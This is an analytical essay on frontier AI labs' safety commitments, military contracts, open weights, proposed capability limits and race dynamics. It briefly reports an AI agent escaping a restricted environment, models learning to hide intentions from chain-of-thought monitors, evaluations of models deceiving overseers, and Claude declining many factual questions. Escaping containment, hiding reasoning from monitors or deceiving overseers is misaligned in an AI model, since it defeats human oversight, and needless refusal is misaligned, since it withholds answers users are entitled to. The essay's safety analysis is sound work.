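In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later asked for the right to use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. When Anthropic refused to drop them in February 2026, the Trump administration labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed its own agreement on 28 February, and Desmarais reported that some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in protest.

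Amodei gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He thought current models weren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence. Better evidence about reliability could therefore resolve his objection to the weapons, but not his objection to surveillance.

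Altman said that OpenAI had the same two limits. But it accepted the Pentagon's "lawful purposes" wording and relied on existing law, on running the models in its own cloud, and on keeping its security-cleared staff involved. Critics said that American law allows a good deal of surveillance, such as buying people's location data from brokers. Within days OpenAI amended the agreement to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data.

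OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed mainly about means. Anthropic wanted a contract that let it refuse, while OpenAI thought laws and technical controls were enough. They also seemed to differ about who should decide. Altman argued that a private company should not have more say than an elected government over national defence. Amodei also thought the military should make military decisions, but he didn't think his company had to supply a tool for every lawful one. They could both oppose mass surveillance and still weigh democratic authority differently against a supplier's right to refuse. Altman did side with Anthropic in opposing the supply-chain label, and he asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the terms it had given OpenAI.

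Before this dispute, in February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported text, Google's AI should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no veto over lawful operations. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February 2026.

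Anthropic therefore lost a customer by refusing, but the military could still get this kind of AI. A federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain label in September 2026, though a court in California had found a parallel label to be unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### The open-weights letter

Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download, set off the dispute over open weights in July 2026. It performed nearly as well as the best American models, and technology companies feared that Washington would respond by restricting open models in general. The companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

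The signatories argued that open models lower prices, let customers avoid dependence on one supplier, and spread the gains from AI beyond a few companies. They accepted that developers can't control or recall a model after publishing its weights. But they thought openness could still make AI safer, because defenders would have tools as good as the attackers' and outsiders could look for flaws that a company might miss in a closed model.

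Amodei agreed with much of this. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese ones, since a ban would be unlikely to affect terrorists or hostile states. But he disputed the signatories' view that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared the opposite, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. In that case, giving both sides the same model would not help much.

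This is mostly a dispute about facts, and Amodei proposed settling it by testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The signatories also supported testing, but they wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warned against premature restrictions. They therefore disagree with Amodei about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. If waiting for a test costs society $100 million and might prevent a $1 trillion disaster, the wait is worthwhile as long as the chance of preventing the disaster is above 1 in 10,000. Two people who accept both cost figures could still disagree about whether to wait if one puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 100,000.

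Each side's arguments match its commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would lose customers to good free ones, though Amodei denied that this was his motive. Many of the signatories sell computing power or build products on models they don't have to pay for. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private, and signing did not oblige them to release anything. Willison was surprised that the signatories defended distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Amodei wanted a crackdown on the "industrial-scale" version, which he said lets Chinese developers get within months of the American frontier. But both he and the signatories wanted targeted rules rather than a ban.

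Four days after the date on the Microsoft letter, staff from several companies that had signed it joined Anthropic staff in *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for tools to slow AI down. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) took this as a sign that other labs increasingly shared Anthropic's main worry, even though Anthropic was isolated on open models.

### How smart should AI be allowed to get?

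On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that this goal was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

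They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they thought even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. On this view, AI should want the right things and people should also stay in charge. Someone who cared only about good outcomes might willingly hand control to an AI that reliably produced them.

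Altman said he and Brockman both considered handing control to AI a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a language model learns to guess the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the tokens that actually came next:

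Loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 25% every time, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely answers. OpenAI's published figures are for log-perplexity, which is another name for loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict data, so better prediction should show when surprising new abilities are likely. OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Pachocki expected further transformative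 abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 but did not know what they would be. He wanted developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross it until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

With perplexity, nobody has to guess in advance which dangerous ability to test for. A limit on computing power has the same advantage, but it misses improvements that let developers get more from the same amount of computing. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

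Losses are hard to compare between companies, though. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each has a total loss of 900. A company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens would report a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 1,200 would report 0.75 and seem much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text, and that text must not have been in any model's training data.

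### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and offered to work on shared measures. His main objection was that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. This stage can make a model far more capable with almost no change in its pretraining loss.

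In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reported the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

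A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan feared that a cap on loss alone would push labs towards smaller pretrained models with heavier and possibly less safe reinforcement learning. He preferred to combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside each lab would check the results.

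The two scientists' views are closer than Faisal's article suggests in presenting this as a rejection of OpenAI's plan. Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" from the start. He also thinks regulators should make labs publish their progress towards AI that improves itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives figures for the share of the company's AI research that AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

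Both companies say they aim to keep AI development under human oversight. They disagree mostly about which measures to use, and partly about a factual question, how closely loss tracks danger. Their goals may also differ. Kaplan justified human oversight by "our uncertainties about alignment", whereas Altman and Brockman would want limits even on a perfectly aligned AI. If researchers ever solved alignment, people who held these two views could want different things. But one phrase in a research post is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do then.

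Neither company has proposed a number for the limit, so we can't compare how much each would give up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman also didn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed their post as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The Decoder found it awkward that OpenAI lists building an automated AI researcher among its core goals alongside a call for an international body that could slow development.

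Each company has delayed some work on its own. OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a restricted environment. In late November, according to Faisal, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. These delays are better evidence of the companies' priorities than the proposals are, though outsiders don't know how much either delay hurt the company.

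### What cooperation has cost so far

The companies have already cooperated on safety in several smaller ways. In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and independent organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on reading models' reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and on hard problems they often need this text as working memory. A person or another AI reading the text may notice a plan to cheat.

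They warned that developers could easily lose this opportunity. If a developer punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them instead of dropping them. New designs might also let models reason in streams of numbers that nobody can read. The paper recommends that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

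The companies gave up almost nothing by putting their names to this paper, which binds nobody. A lab that followed its advice could lose a lot, because it might have to give up a cheaper or more capable design that its rivals were free to use. By November 2026 Pachocki, one of the paper's authors, was suggesting a successor to this kind of monitoring as the milestone for passing the first limit. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, were also authors.

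In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Each gave the other access with some safeguards turned off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of the questions but made more mistakes.

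This last result reflects a difference in how the products are built to balance the risk of a wrong answer against the risk of giving none. If a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, Claude's caution is sensible, but a user who would rather have a guess might prefer OpenAI's models. The exchange took up staff time at both companies and caused each some embarrassment, but neither had to share an unreleased model or let the other delay a launch. Around the start of August, after the tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. Both companies still published their results later that month.

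The most permanent arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members have helped pay for a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They also develop common testing methods. One of the forum's technical reports describes how to test whether a model would help with a biological attack. Novices attempt the key steps in a simulation, some with the model and some without it, and testers measure how much more often the group with the model succeeds.

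Members contribute fees, staff time and some confidential information, all of which are minor for companies of this size. In return, every lab benefits from learning about a new attack before it happens to them. The Forum cannot make a member postpone a model. Companies would also find it hard to agree on delays privately, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

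OpenAI and Anthropic gave up more valuable secrets when they published their loss curves in late 2026. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for sharing the figures "at a real cost to itself" and called on Anthropic and Google to do the same. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve 12 days after OpenAI's. That day, his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with far less computing power than outsiders had assumed.

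## Do companies keep their published safety commitments?

A lab that slows down alongside its rivals has to trust them to keep their word. AI companies have been making public safety promises long enough for outsiders to check some of them, and three teams have scored companies on a large scale. All three relied mainly on what the companies publish, so their scores measure documents more than conduct. Tracking individual promises over several years is slower but more informative.

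### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model), and reporting publicly on what their models can do.

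In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The commitment on risks to society, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team and whether it takes steps to protect children. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

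The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 questions, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it lists fit only the lower figure. Three companies met two of the three criteria, and the remaining two can have met at most one each, which makes 8 out of a possible 48.)

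A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so it may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A lab might guard its weights well but not say how, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three criteria. The others could probably have disclosed something without giving much away.

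High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated audio and images, though many of them don't make models that produce either. All 16 got credit for reporting their models' capabilities, which a company would do anyway to attract customers. The researchers also gave credit for any step that fitted a commitment, even if the company did something else that contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

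The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. A company that had always tested its models would score the same as one that started testing because of its promise to the White House.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. The institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It also sent each company 35 questions about subjects they rarely discuss in public, such as whistleblowing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) replied. xAI had taken part before but did not reply this time.

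Seven outside experts graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Each expert graded the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, though the text of the index lists OpenAI's grade as a C+. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ on existential safety.

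These grades measure how good a company's practices are, so a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still fail. But the graders also checked what had happened to earlier promises. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. One grader thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

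The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and a company can improve its grade by agreeing with it. One indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that considers the ban a mistake could therefore lose marks for disagreeing about policy. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators, and graders were free to ignore them, so the effect is probably small. The institute publishes only the graders' averages, so it is harder to judge how much they disagreed with one another.

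### What safety frameworks commit companies to

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, a promise that is easy to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve had done so and six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not.

Stelling and her colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, which for biological risks could be a number of deaths. A framework could score anywhere from 0% for not mentioning a subject to 100% for covering it in exemplary detail, and "we will" scored higher than "we may consider".

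Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and the median company 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each subject from the 12 frameworks would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal using provisions that already exist.

Stelling and colleagues accept the fair objection that aviation had decades of accidents to learn from and frontier AI hasn't, and they describe their standard as deliberately ambitious. The larger problem is that they scored only what companies wrote down. A company could earn marks for promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor who asks no difficult questions. SaferAI had also helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third. The paper discloses this, but the result still warrants caution.

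The table compares the three sets of scores for some of the best-known companies.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Safety index, mid-2026 | Safety framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | 34% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | C | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | 21% |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | 16% |

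Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three assessments, which is some evidence that they take their commitments more seriously than other companies do. But the three results aren't independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence to assess frameworks, and all three teams reward companies for publishing a lot. The first and last columns use different scales, so a lower percentage in the last column doesn't mean that a company got worse. In that column, Google DeepMind scored slightly below Meta partly because its framework relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

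Vague wording now also reduces a developer's legal risk. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, and a promise only to consider a safety measure is hard to violate.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

A company may keep a safety commitment, break it, or revise it openly by announcing the change before acting against the old version. It may also leave the commitment too vague for anyone to tell whether it was kept.

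In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did, because it feared a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

Applying the trigger requires judgement, even though it includes a number. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so someone has to decide which work counts. Someone also has to estimate the rival's chances and judge whether it is value-aligned and safety-conscious. The clause applies only if the rival gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. If OpenAI and a rival each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could reasonably say that the rival had not got close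 first.

Altman left the clause out of his April 2026 principles and gave no reason, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Nothing has clearly triggered the promise, so OpenAI has neither kept nor broken it, and the company hasn't openly withdrawn it. The promise is best classified as left vague. OpenAI could settle the matter by stating whether the clause still applies and who would decide whether a rival qualified.

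### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was supposed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, had left. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to getting 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI said it closed the team to integrate the work more deeply into the rest of its research.

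If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke the promise as the team understood it. But the literal promise was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, spread over four years, and AI companies have since bought far more. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI may well have used that much on alignment by now, but it hasn't published the figures needed to check.

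How a lab divides its computing power is also a good test of its priorities, because product teams want it as well. A lab can hire safety researchers without giving them enough chips for their experiments. The promise would have been checkable if it had stated a number of chip-hours per year, explained which projects counted as alignment, and let an outsider look at the records.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

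Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became able to do more dangerous things, and it committed Anthropic to pause if it didn't have them. A second version in October 2024 gave the company more flexibility in how to meet its standards. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had not met the exact requirements of the first version in a few cases, which it considered minor.

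Anthropic kept an important part of the promise in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it turned on the stricter protections its policy required. But shortly beforehand, version 2.2 of the policy had narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights. An outsider can't easily tell whether this change corrected an unrealistic rule or weakened the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it.

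Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors are doing. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also promised regular risk reports and outside review of some of them. METR's critical but uncut review of the Opus 4.6 report is a sign that Anthropic has taken this part of the policy seriously.

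Anthropic openly revised a promise in its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues cite its "extensive public reasoning" for the change as proof that companies can explain such revisions. The Future of Life Institute still urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

Anthropic was open about withdrawing its promise to pause alone, but that doesn't answer the main criticism. Such a promise matters only when rivals haven't paused, so Anthropic withdrew it for the situation it was meant to cover. People who had trusted the company partly because of the promise had no say. Still, the argument for withdrawing it could be correct, and keeping a harmful promise out of pride would be irresponsible.

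Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks in November 2026, nine months after it dropped the pledge, even though it no longer had any duty to pause unilaterally. Dropping a promise is evidence that a company wants more freedom, but it is weaker evidence of how the company will use that freedom.

### Google and weapons

Google made its promise about weapons in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to help analyse drone footage. The company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

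In February 2025, Google replaced its list of AI applications it would not pursue with a more general promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

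Google also revised this promise openly, publishing the new principles and its reasons more than a year before it reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's "lawful purposes" wording. But it could have been more open, since its announcement focused on the new principles and many people learned from journalists that Google had dropped the old list.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, like Google, once banned military uses, and that all of them reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic still banned two uses and lost a customer over them, as described earlier. Some of its competitors dropped their promises about military use before those promises had cost them nearly as much.

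### Promises that got vaguer, and some that companies kept

xAI broke a promise in July 2025. It had committed in its framework to sharing the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of the framework had also set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking, and the final version of the framework, published in August, no longer included them.

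Stelling and colleagues found other changes between xAI's two versions. In the draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. In the final version, xAI dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

Google DeepMind's framework also became less specific in 2025. The earlier version covered AI that could substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The next version compared the speed-up only with "historical rates". It also allowed the company to justify releasing a model by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. Under that rule, each company could relax its standards a little because another already had, and the whole industry could gradually become less careful.

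Neither company explained these changes clearly. Some changes may have corrected rules that didn't work, and a company can tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public version. Outsiders can't tell whether either happened when a framework gives no reasons for its revisions, so these promises belong with the vague ones.

Companies have also kept some useful promises, which attract less attention. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has given independent testers early versions of its models before release, starting with GPT-4. Outsiders tested whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, or help plan laboratory experiments. This fits the White House commitment on outside testing, although the account is OpenAI's own.

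For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), some companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote the public report, but the companies approved which confidential details it could include.

### Opening the doors to outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Within a week, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, set out conditions for evaluators working inside the two companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

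OpenAI published its own plans on 22 September. 杨, in *OpenAI新举措*, reported for a Chinese financial news site that OpenAI had usually invited outsiders to test a model just before release, and now wanted them to examine training and internal testing as well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, noted that OpenAI also wanted time to fix any problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is standard for security flaws, because early publication helps attackers, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company's safety tests are poor.

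In November came OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
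| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

This access covers things outsiders seldom see, including unreleased models and records of their training, but it is much narrower than an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

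In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because an internal model can cause harm before the public has heard of it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

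Some limits on evaluators are reasonable. Ordinary employees can read a great deal but can't publish it, so an evaluator with an employee's access and complete freedom to publish would have more power than anyone on the staff. OpenAI told NPR that the industry doesn't have standards for this kind of assessment yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

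The restriction on conversations is harder to defend. Staff know which tests everyone distrusts and which warnings managers ignored, but an evaluator who has to go through the company may never learn to ask about them. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, its former contact with METR, even approved staff may say as little as possible.

The rules on publishing Apollo's findings could have been more restrictive. Apollo says OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can also say how any redactions affected its conclusions. None of the 12 frameworks Stelling and colleagues studied included a promise to let outsiders publish their findings without interference.

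Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but he thought the pilot clearly did not meet Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention the pledge, which he took as a possible sign of retreat.

Anthropic's version of the promise is also incomplete. In September, the company said it would bring in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. METR also used Anthropic's internal data for its November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

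By early December, OpenAI had partly kept Altman's promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't agreed on the details. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked to see and which requests OpenAI refused, which should make it easier to tell whether OpenAI is getting closer to keeping the promise or further from it.

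## Why can people who share a safety goal act against it?

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if others did not, it argued that less careful competitors would carry on. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can lead people to take risks that none of them wants.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

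Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own safety level alone. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

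| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. A larger µ makes a disaster less likely because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

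Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also increases the danger, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.4. At the same enmity, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability all keep full safety, because a small cut is too unlikely to decide the race.

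This result depends on each team choosing only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, and finds that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from speeding up. Frontier labs release models every few months and watch each other closely, so this model is probably the better guide to whether they should publish figures like loss curves.

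### Two teams and a shortcut

Suppose two teams are equally likely to win if both keep full safety. Winning is then worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − e, so each team's expected payoff is 1 − e/2. If one team could win for certain by cutting its safety to 0.9, its expected payoff would be 0.9, so it would gain from the cut only if e were above 0.2.

If both teams cut, they are level again, but now there is a 10% chance of disaster. This is what one team can expect in each situation:

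| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep full safety | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Only this team cuts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only the rival cuts | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Both cut | 0.675 | 0.855 |

At an enmity of 0.5, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cutting safety, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had cut it. Each would also gain by breaking a promise to stay safe, so somebody would have to enforce the promise. At an enmity of 0.1, a team does better by cutting safety only if it expects its rival to cut too. If it expects the rival to keep full safety, it does best by doing the same, so a promise that both teams believe could be enough.

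Distrust can cause a race even without enmity. When e is 0, neither team minds who builds AI as long as it is safe. Suppose a safe outcome is worth 1 and a disaster 0, and one team is about to lose to a rival that it thinks is only 60% safe. Losing is then worth 0.6 to that team. If it can win by cutting its own safety to 79%, winning is worth 0.79, so it gains by cutting safety even though it accepts a 21% chance of disaster. The rival may in fact have been perfectly safe, and may have distrusted the first team just as much.

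The formula for teams that know only their own capability gives a similar result. With two teams and µ at 1, the risk is still about 33% as enmity approaches zero. Less capable teams take bigger risks in this version, so a team that became more careful might lose to a less careful one.

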